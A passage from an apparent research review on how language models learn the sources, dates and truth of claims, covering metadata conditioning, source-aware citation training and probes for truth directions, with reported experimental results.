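The result for the first claim looks like a success only with a full stop. Without it, r/conspiracy drops off the list, and the two opposite claims share their two most probable sources. (On r/eli5, people ask for simple explanations.) The ranking therefore depends on topic and punctuation as well as on the claim. Keskar and colleagues point out that competing claims often appear in the same places and warn against treating the ranking as a measure of truth. It doesn't measure endorsement either, since a forum where people often quote a claim to reject it will also make the claim more probable.

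### Putting the year before the text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, used the same approach for dates. For training, they took a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018, split them into sentences, and hid a name or date in each sentence. They put a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front and trained T5 to fill the gap. For comparison, they trained one model on the same sentences without the year, and nine models on one year each.

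They tested the models on news and on facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no year | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model, year before the text | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
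| Nine models, one per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |

The model trained without years often gave whichever answer was most prominent over the whole period. For the head of the British government in 2011, its answer was Theresa May, while the model trained with years gave David Cameron. But adding years improved scores by only one or two points, so most errors had other causes.

The year labels also made the model easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture of old articles and articles from 2019, the model trained with year labels learned the new material and lost little of the old. With an equal mixture, 10,000 further training steps worked as well as retraining for 300,000 steps.

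In the news test, the year is when the article was published, while in the test of changing facts it is a year in which the fact was true. The model can transfer what it learned from one to the other because most news is about the present. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that the two dates can differ. In their news data, 3.9 percent of sentences name a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 percent name the year of publication, so nearly half of the sentences that name a year in this range name a year other than the year of publication. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a later method that treats the two dates separately, training a model both to predict when a document was written and to fill in dates hidden in its text.

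If the label is always the date of writing, reading it backwards could show when a claim was circulating, without a series of separate models like the one that Faro and colleagues trained. One would compute the probability of the claim after each year t, and once without a year:

gain(t) = log₂ p(claim | year t) − log₂ p(claim)

By Bayes' rule, this equals log₂ of p(year t | claim) divided by p(year t). A gain of three bits for 2012 would mean that a text opening with the Nibiru claim is eight times as likely to come from 2012 as training text in general. Dividing by p(year t) corrects for uneven amounts of text across years, which are a problem when comparing separate models. Refutations would distort the result with either method. Dhingra and colleagues did not run this calculation, which would better suit a model that predicts whole texts than theirs, which fills gaps in sentences.

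### Marking the text worth remembering

Later work used source labels to make training more efficient. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people and measured how much of this information small models stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the training text described a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in the text. This "junk" reduced the amount the model stored about the first group by a factor of about 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every biography from that group, the amount fell by only a factor of two.

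They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. But all the biographies were fictional. The useful ones differed from the junk in how often their facts recurred, so the token marked text that was worth memorising, whether or not it was true. A doomsday site that repeated the Nibiru story thousands of times would also count as rich in knowledge by this standard.

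### Training with web addresses

Gao and colleagues tried real web addresses on ordinary web text. Their method has three steps:

1. They put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document. They used only the name of the site and left out the rest of the address.
2. The model processes the address and the document together, but the training penalty counts only the words of the document. In early tests, including the address in the penalty made the model slightly worse.
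3. For the last 10 percent of training, they left out the addresses so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 percent after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Skipping the last step lowered the average to 50.3 percent when the test questions had no address. The addresses didn't make the finished model better at predicting ordinary text.

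The address also affects the finished model's answers, despite the last step. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent without an address, 60.9 percent after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent after 4chan's. With Wikipedia's address in front, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model without an address. Invented addresses work too. Gao and colleagues put "www.factquizmaster.com", which is not a real site, before science questions. The model can't have learned anything about that site, so it must be responding to the words in the address.

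To find out what the labels contribute, they trained further models with other labels in place of the site's name.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Last part of the site's name, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Name of the site | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| Topic in two or three words, written by another model | 56.6 |

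The random strings are the most informative result. A string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" contains no information about a site, but putting it before all of the site's documents and no others worked as well as using the site's real name, so the benefit comes from grouping documents together. This is encouraging for provenance, because developers could label a community's posts without describing the community. But topic labels worked almost as well, so the improvement is not evidence that models represent sources as such, and none of these tests involved asking a model where a text came from.

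Using only the site's name also discards the date, which many news sites include in the full address, as in the CNN examples from CTRL. Full addresses did no better than site names on the ten tests, but knowing when a page was written would help little on those tests.

### Which labels help

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put a full web address (URL), a quality score, or a topic and format category before each document, and left the label empty for 10 percent of the text throughout training. The model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topics didn't speed up training.

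The advantage appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. With those examples, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8 percent and the ordinary model scored 46.7. Without them, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried Gao and colleagues' schedule, which includes addresses for the first 90 percent of training and then drops them, but found no improvement. They suggest that different data, models and test software may explain why.

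Topics were still useful for controlling what the model wrote. They compared the model's scores for each possible next token with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary labelled prediction. They mostly used γ = 1.5, which makes the text more typical of the label than it would be with γ = 1.

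*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, revised the conclusion about topics and quality. The earlier labels had been too coarse, with three levels of quality and 576 combinations of topic and format. A model trained with quality scores to one decimal place needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, and one trained with free-form descriptions of topic and format needed 80 billion. The researchers also put the labels after the text and trained the model to predict them. The table gives average scores on nine tests, where the ordinary model again scored 46.7.

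| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, one decimal place | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Putting web addresses at the end of training texts barely improved general knowledge. But it trains a model to predict which site a text came from, so that model would be the more interesting one to test for provenance.

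Fan and colleagues did probe the models' activations for related information, namely a document's topic and its author. Probes on the 100th token of a document predicted its topic better in the models trained with topic or quality labels in front of the text than in the ordinary model. The authorship task, which was to identify which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article, was too easy to be informative, because probes on the later layers got every article right.

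Some large models have since been trained with source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model that uses 11 billion weights at a time, describes putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the labels and the text, and after that only the text. The report does not list the date among the labels.

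### What a model doesn't learn when it has the label

When a text begins with a label giving its source, a model doesn't need to infer the source. In the earlier example of a sentence about Nibiru with two possible sources, a model reduced its training penalty by inferring from the word "predicted" that the text was an encyclopedia article. If the encyclopedia's address had come first, this inference would not have reduced the penalty, so training would not have encouraged the model to learn it.

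Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested whether this happens. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They trained small models on these strings, half of which had a label revealing one, three or all five of the choices behind their grammar. They trained another model without any labels.

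They then gave the models unlabelled strings and used linear probes to predict the choices from the activations. After five tokens, the probes could do this for the model trained without labels, but performed close to chance for the models whose labels had revealed three or five choices. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the difference had disappeared.

The same pattern appeared when Higuchi and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a string and checked whether its completion was grammatical.

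| Choices revealed in training | After 5 tokens | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

They explain this using the weighted average over possible sources, with the label in place of the source. Labelled strings give the model practice at predicting what comes next when it has the label, but not at working out the label from the text. When the beginning of a string is long, the label is easy to work out, so the model benefits from its better knowledge of each grammar.

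Training with dates and sources attached is the most obvious way to teach a model about provenance. But a bare claim is a very short text, so if the result carries over to real language, this training could make the model worse at recognising who makes a claim like "A hidden planet will pass close to the Earth". Chatbots would most need that ability with bare claims, because users rarely say where they found a claim.

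The drawback may be smaller in practice. The single word "Nibiru" narrows down the possible sources far more than five symbols from an artificial grammar do. The labels also had almost no effect on how well the models predicted the next symbol of real strings, even near the beginning. On real text, the model that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained with addresses did no worse than the ordinary one on short prompts. But those prompts tested general knowledge, and the topic probes in the follow-up used up to 100 tokens, so neither result shows what happens with a single claim.

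Inferring the label from the claim, as in CTRL, would avoid the problem. This requires only estimates of the claim's probability after each label, which labelled training improves. But someone has to run the model once for every possible source or year, and the model can't use the result in its own answers unless someone includes it in the prompt.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to state the document behind each answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The training had two stages:

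1. The model trained on all the documents with their identifiers.
2. The model trained on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the identifier of the right document.

They then asked about the other half of the documents, whose identifiers the model had encountered only in the first stage. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. With random eight-digit identifiers, it cited the right document 39.8 percent of the time. A program limited the model to identifiers that existed.

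Putting the identifier only at the beginning or only at the end of each document gave poor results. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that in both cases the model connected the identifier with the document as a whole and not with each fact in it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence fixed this, but it increased the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the end also worked if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

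The model also needed several versions of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Without them, it could answer questions but not cite sources. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A claim that many sites repeat may therefore be easy for a model to learn but hard for it to connect with any of those sites.

The model could have chosen identifiers just by matching surnames, so Khalifa and colleagues compared its ten most probable identifiers for questions about different people with the same surname. The lists hardly overlapped, which suggests that the model was not just matching names.

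Few researchers have trained models to do this. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, finds that 72 percent of approaches to citing from a model's own weights test existing models without changing their design or training data. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), the main successor to source-aware training, Huang, Chen and colleagues moved from invented biographies to real documents. They further trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, together with invented articles that could not have been in the models' earlier training data. Each document's title served as its identifier, and another model wrote titles for web pages that lacked a good one.

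Putting the title at the end of each passage had little effect, so Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers. Some questions were about the contents of a named document. Others were about facts from several related documents, and their answers included the titles. The table shows the percentage of the larger model's citations that were correct.

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented articles |
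|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only taught the citation format | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Titles after passages | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Synthetic questions added | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

The high starting score on Wikipedia partly reflects guessing, because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. Putting the title after every fact had worked on the synthetic biographies but scored only 2.5 percent on the scientific papers and the invented articles. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025 without this training, scored 23.0 percent on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers, but it had no list of valid titles to choose from.

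In a separate experiment on the invented articles alone, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model could be guessing citations from the titles. They compared each question and answer with all 6,822 titles and found that, on average, 207 other titles were closer in meaning than the right one. Even on the questions where the title was least helpful, 40 percent of the model's citations were correct.

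The same experiment showed that a model can memorise a document's source without being able to use it. Training repeatedly on the same passages raised the model's accuracy at naming a title from the full document from 27.0 to 74.6 percent, but its accuracy at naming the title from a question and its own answer fell from 7.8 to 6.0 percent. Training with the synthetic questions gave scores of 95.2 and 54.2 percent on the same two tests. Attaching web addresses or dates to whole pages could easily produce the same failure. A model might recognise a complete ZetaTalk page but be unable to connect a sentence about Nibiru with the site.

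A correct citation would still give only part of a claim's provenance. It would give a document's title, and anyone with the training data could then look up the date and community. A more serious limitation is that Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document, and Huang and colleagues scored citations by whether they matched a reference document or supported the answer. For a claim like Nibiru, a tabloid article from 2017 supports the answer as well as Lieder's page from the 1990s does, and these scores don't reward a model for citing the earlier one.

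## Whether models separate what is true from what is widely believed

A model that could identify the source of every claim would still have to distinguish true claims from false ones. It learns to do this from the same text as everything else. People get many things right, so whether a claim is true helps predict what they write about it, but so do the claim's popularity and the writer's habits. A model might therefore seem to represent truth when it has learned only which claims most people accept, or which claims come from sources that are usually reliable. In the second case, its estimate of whether a claim is true would depend on rough information about where the claim came from.

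### Popular misconceptions

Much of the worry that models repeat popular errors comes from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions are mostly about misconceptions, such as the belief that blood type influences personality. A model that imitates what people write will often answer these questions wrongly. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, reports that TruthfulQA originally found larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones, as one would expect if the larger models were simply better at learning what people say.

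That finding has not held up as a general rule. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a follow-up in which truthfulness rose again once models passed a certain size. Newer models also repeat some misconceptions less than people do. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), four models endorsed between 8 and 24 percent of the myths when asked neutrally. People endorsed 51 percent in one set of results and 63 percent in another. The models endorsed more myths when the prompt expressed belief in them.

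TruthfulQA is among the most cited tests of factual accuracy, and developers often report scores on it. But a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, so the test needs a second score for how informative the answers are. Joshi and colleagues also point out that "no" is often the right answer, because many questions assume something false. The questions have been public since 2021, so current models may have been trained on them. A high score is now weak evidence that a model separates what is true from what is widely believed, though the questions remain useful for experiments on activations.

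### How researchers find truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They saved Llama-2's activations at the end of each statement and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

A new statement with activation x gets the score θ · x, and a high score means it resembles the true statements. In the larger models, directions found using one kind of statement also classified other kinds well. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95 percent accuracy.

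The direction also affected the model's output. Marks and Tegmark gave the 13-billion-weight model statements about Spanish words and had it label each one true or false. They added the direction, θ, to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting false statements toward "true" and 0.97 for shifting true statements toward "false".

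To check that the probes were not just measuring how probable the words were, they included negations. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, yet "France" is the country the model considers most probable after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on text that ended in either a very probable or an improbable token and had nothing to do with facts. These probes did worse than chance on some statements where truth and probability pointed in opposite directions. So the truth probes were detecting more than probable wording. (Adding the direction from the probable text did change the model's labels considerably, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.)

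This control doesn't address popular belief, because hardly anyone believes that Paris is outside France, however the sentence is worded. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish truth from being "commonly believed".

Burns and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe p to minimise

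loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe when the probabilities of the two answers don't add up to 1, and the second discourages giving both a probability of one half. If the question is whether Nibiru will hit the Earth, a probe that gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.8 has a loss of 0.02, while one that gives each 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The idea was that few things in a network other than its knowledge would meet both conditions.

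### Whose belief a probe detects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the rules perfectly. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" whenever the question mentions a planet, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero, although it contains no information about which answers are right.

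They then showed that this can happen in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to half of them and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many instead perfectly separated the reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed".

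In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe could do this by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment is less open to that explanation. Its examples showed an Alice who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but the prompt didn't state her answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

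These results don't transfer directly to probes trained with labels, which worked well in all the experiments. But labels can't separate truth from belief when the two agree throughout the training data. Farquhar and colleagues also expect models to have many features that represent what particular groups believe, because these help predict internet text. A feature that represents what believers in Nibiru think could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

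Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, repeat the objection that a probe may detect how commonly people hold a belief. They don't test this objection, but say their results are valuable no matter whose the apparent beliefs are. They tested whether a probe's score for one statement changes sensibly when another statement comes before it. The scores responded to relevant statements, but often also to statements that should have made no difference. Moving the first statement's activation along the probe's direction could change the score of the next statement, so the model appears to use this information when it draws conclusions.

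Other work suggests that a model can represent several beliefs at once. Schouten and colleagues describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes recovered both what a character in a story believed and what was true. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study of two models working together, in which one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a proposition was true.

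### How well truth directions generalise

A probe can read at most the model's own estimate of what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to a model's answers. The probes' scores helped predict whether the model would retract an answer, and may reflect the model's judgement of that answer, which can be wrong. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that many earlier results depend on unrealistic synthetic statements, and they introduce a harder dataset of plausible ones.

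Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to dividing every statement into true and false. A model may have too little information to support either a claim or its negation, but an ordinary probe will still label the claim true or false. They trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and combined the three scores into probabilities. Across 16 models, they found that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one line, and that "neither" has its own signal. Common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

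The statements in the third category use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The probe therefore learns to recognise claims about unknown things. It may not help with Nibiru, which many web pages discuss, or with claims that informed people disagree about.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on whether models separate truth from popularity in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences to get a direction. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the answer furthest along this direction scored 80.4 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 28.7 percent when using the model's own probabilities.

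A direction fitted to school science questions worked much less well on TruthfulQA than one fitted to TruthfulQA itself. In the three smallest models, the science direction raised scores by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 38 to 45 for the TruthfulQA direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles in most of the models. If the science direction represented truth regardless of popularity, it should also have worked on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. But the tests also differ in style. Right answers in TruthfulQA often reject the question's premise, and a direction fitted to it could favor such answers without representing truth.

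Armstrong and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about correctness than a model's answers use. Stricter comparisons have found much smaller differences:

- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer does as well as probes or better.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor that used only the model's outputs. The AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions and by at most 0.004 on a second task, where it was already close to its maximum.
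- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about three percentage points at most, compared with the best predictor based on the prompt. This difference was within the noise.

Probes can sometimes recover information that a model's answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a task where an ant moves around a grid and the wording of a proposed final position gives no clue to whether it is right. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. On long paths that the model could not follow, both were close to chance. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear formulas fitted to activations often estimate regional or company statistics better than the model's written answers do, especially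 for less common statistics. These formulas might combine related information, such as a region's wealth or population, to estimate a number that the model never stored.

For most questions, then, a truth probe is unlikely to be much more accurate than the model's answer. If a model has learned a popular error as fact, its probe will probably classify the error as true.

### Inferring truth from the kind of source

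Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn about truth by grouping sources. Their *persona hypothesis* builds on the idea of a weighted average over possible sources, and adds that some sources resemble one another. For example, the BBC and the New York Times share many beliefs and a formal style. A model could learn that text with these features tends to contain certain claims, and apply what it learned about the group to topics where it has less information about each source. Probes that rated the politics of both politicians and news outlets suggest that models relate different kinds of source in this way.

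Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations predict the truthfulness of its answer before it starts writing. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early chat model, trained probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The best layer gave an F1 score of about 65 percent, and accuracy reached about 70 percent. They take this as evidence that Alpaca infers from the question whether to answer as a truthful kind of source would.

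Joshi and colleagues' probe beats guessing by less than it appears to. In their related fine-tuning experiment, Alpaca answered 61 percent of the test questions untruthfully, so always predicting "untruthful" would be right about that often. The probe might also detect that a question is difficult or assumes something false. It beat guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic alone doesn't explain the result, but a classifier that used only the words of the question would be a better control.

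They next fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on other TruthfulQA questions and on a separate collection of misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of answers that people judged truthful.

| Training | Other TruthfulQA questions | Separate misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
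| General trivia questions | 15.2 | 45.3 |

The questions were factually unrelated, so the model could not have learned the right answers from the training examples. It also improved on categories that Joshi and colleagues left out of the training data, and training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning selects a kind of source the model already represents. On the separate misconceptions, however, the decline after training on false answers was clear, but the improvement after training on true answers was well within the margin of error. Part of the improvement on TruthfulQA could therefore come from learning to answer "no" more often.

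In the second part of the study, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic written by invented agents. Each made-up operator had two meanings, and they randomly chose one to be true. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful agent would usually write that combining 3 and 2 gives 5, while an untruthful agent would usually write that it gives 1. Every equation began with a symbol for its agent.

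In one version, two agents were truthful at least 80 percent of the time on every operator, and two were truthful at most 20 percent of the time. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Probes for whether the network would answer truthfully were tested on operators they had not been fitted to, and they did better in the first version.

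The researchers then added agents whose equations never used one of the four operators. When the training data contained a truthful group, the network predicted that an agent who was truthful elsewhere would also be truthful on the missing operator. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful of these agents would be wrong, because the most similar agent in the data was wrong on that operator. Further probes found both answers in the activations whichever agent was writing, as if the network computed both and selected one.

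The arithmetic experiment shows that a network can use groups of sources to predict claims it has never seen a particular source make. But "true" was only a label in this experiment, and swapping it with "false" would not have changed the networks' training. The networks learned which agents agree with one another. The same mechanism would let a model predict a doomsday community's opinions, and by itself it gives the model no reason to prefer NASA's. Real text also rarely starts with a symbol for its source, and truthful people don't agree about everything.

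The style of a prompt can lead a model to repeat a discarded belief. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), an ordinary base model wrote that the heavens revolve around the Earth in response to 13 percent of astronomy prompts and 15 percent of declarative ones in a premodern style, compared with 5 percent of questions.

A truth direction could also form without any groups of sources. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements appeared with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false, because a false statement early in a text made later false statements more likely. Careful and careless writers would produce such text, so the two explanations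 are compatible, but they make different predictions about a page of accurate astronomy in Lieder's style. After reading it, a model that checks statements against memorised facts should expect more accurate statements, while a model that relies on style should expect false ones.

Joshi and colleagues mention another possibility, that models learn the "true" and "false" labels people give to claims on fact-checking sites. This would work for Nibiru, which has been refuted many times, but not for obscure claims.

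### Claims people once believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closest to separating truth from past belief. To test Llama 3.3 70B with a truth probe, they had another model write false statements for each of 15 historical characters, some real and some generic. Each character's set included statements that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and statements they would have rejected.

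Errors that were accepted at the time scored −1.10 on the probe on average, slightly below the −0.97 of errors that were rejected at the time. Statements accepted then and still considered true scored +0.41. If the probe measured whether people had ever widely believed a statement, the accepted errors should have scored higher than the rejected ones. A second probe, trained to separate the two kinds of error, was right 95.2 percent of the time, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

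This suggests that activations contain information about past acceptance that is separate from truth, which is very close to what a representation of provenance would require. But the instructions for one set specified superseded theories and old medical beliefs, while those for the other specified a mixture that included invented historical events. The second probe could therefore have learned to tell theories from invented events. A classifier that used only the words would help to check this.

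The experiment also can't separate truth from present belief, because modern writers reject the aether and Llama's training text is mostly modern. Sturgeon and colleagues included true claims that people of the time would have rejected, such as germ theory for earlier characters. Without role-play, the truth probe scored these only slightly lower than truths accepted at the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets covered different topics, and nearly everyone accepts both today.

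They also had the model play the characters. After fine-tuning on answers in character, it spoke convincingly as Darwin or Herodotus, but the characters' false beliefs moved only 0.05 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true beliefs. More intensive character training moved the false beliefs 0.12 of the way, and the model then defended them 62 percent of the time. So truth probes trained on labelled statements don't simply follow whoever is speaking, as some of the unsupervised probes did with Alice, though more intensive training can shift their results.

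### Claims that would separate the explanations

The Nibiru claim is a poor test by itself because it is false, most people reject it, and few reliable sources support it, so a low score fits every explanation. Researchers would need claims for which truth, popularity and the usual reliability of the source do not all match, such as a true claim that most people reject. The table shows the score each explanation predicts.

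| Claim | Probe detects truth | Probe detects popularity | Probe detects reliable kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular error that specialists reject | Low | High | Low |
| A fact that only specialists know | High | Low | High |
| A scientific consensus that is wrong | Low | High | High |
| A truth that only unreliable groups assert | High | Low | Low |

TruthfulQA consists largely of questions about false claims that many people believe. These claims may be common among people but rare in the training text, so researchers would have to count how often they are endorsed in that text. Nobody appears to have tested models on a set of claims that are true but accepted by only a small group today.

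The last two rows pose a further problem, because researchers need to know that the consensus is wrong or that the small group is right. Models trained on text from known periods would help, since researchers can use later science to label the claims. But no model could identify an error if all the evidence in its training text supported it. Most biologists in 1930 thought that human cells had 48 chromosomes rather than 46, and a model trained only on their work would have little evidence against that number.

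A fairer test would use claims whose evidence was already available. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, citing matching rocks and fossils, but most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Researchers could collect minority claims from before 1930 that later proved right, and match each with one that proved wrong but had similar numbers and kinds of supporters. They could then apply a truth probe to a model trained only on pre-1930 text. If the probe gave higher scores to the claims that proved right, neither popularity nor the sources' reputation could explain the difference.

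## Whether source information makes a model more truthful

Information about sources could make a model more truthful at two stages. During training, the model could learn more from a statement if its source has usually been right. When answering a question, it could give more weight to a claim in the prompt if the prompt attributes it to a reliable source. Experiments with artificial data show that small models can learn more from reliable sources. In experiments with prompts, a source's reliability often doesn't affect a model's answer, even when the model can rate that reliability correctly.

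### Learning more from a reliable source

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran the study whose data the learning-order experiments later adapted. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts were definitions like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. Each tag was a random string, so the model could not have learned anything about it before. Other texts were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did (queen). The researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

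1. The model trained on definitions with two tags, and on questions and answers about the same aliases. For the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. For the unreliable tag, they never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions.

Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It had *internalised* these definitions more, meaning it treated them as true when answering later questions. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with different tags and aliases. The second stage did not reward this difference, because it contained no questions and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, since the model had learned from one set of texts how much to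 learn from another.

The model also had to link separate documents, because no text contained both a definition and a question. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found that models can use facts from their training documents in this way when those facts aren't in the prompt.

Gradients offer a partial explanation. In plain gradient descent, a training step on a definition d changes the weights by −η∇L(d), where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The loss on a question q then changes by about

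change in L(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

A definition therefore helps with a question only if their gradients point in similar directions. After the first stage, the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with the gradients for the matching questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that training in small batches, with few examples per weight update, encourages this alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches and nearly vanished when each batch contained the whole dataset. But the model then did worse on every kind of question, so batch size may not be the direct cause. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion weights.

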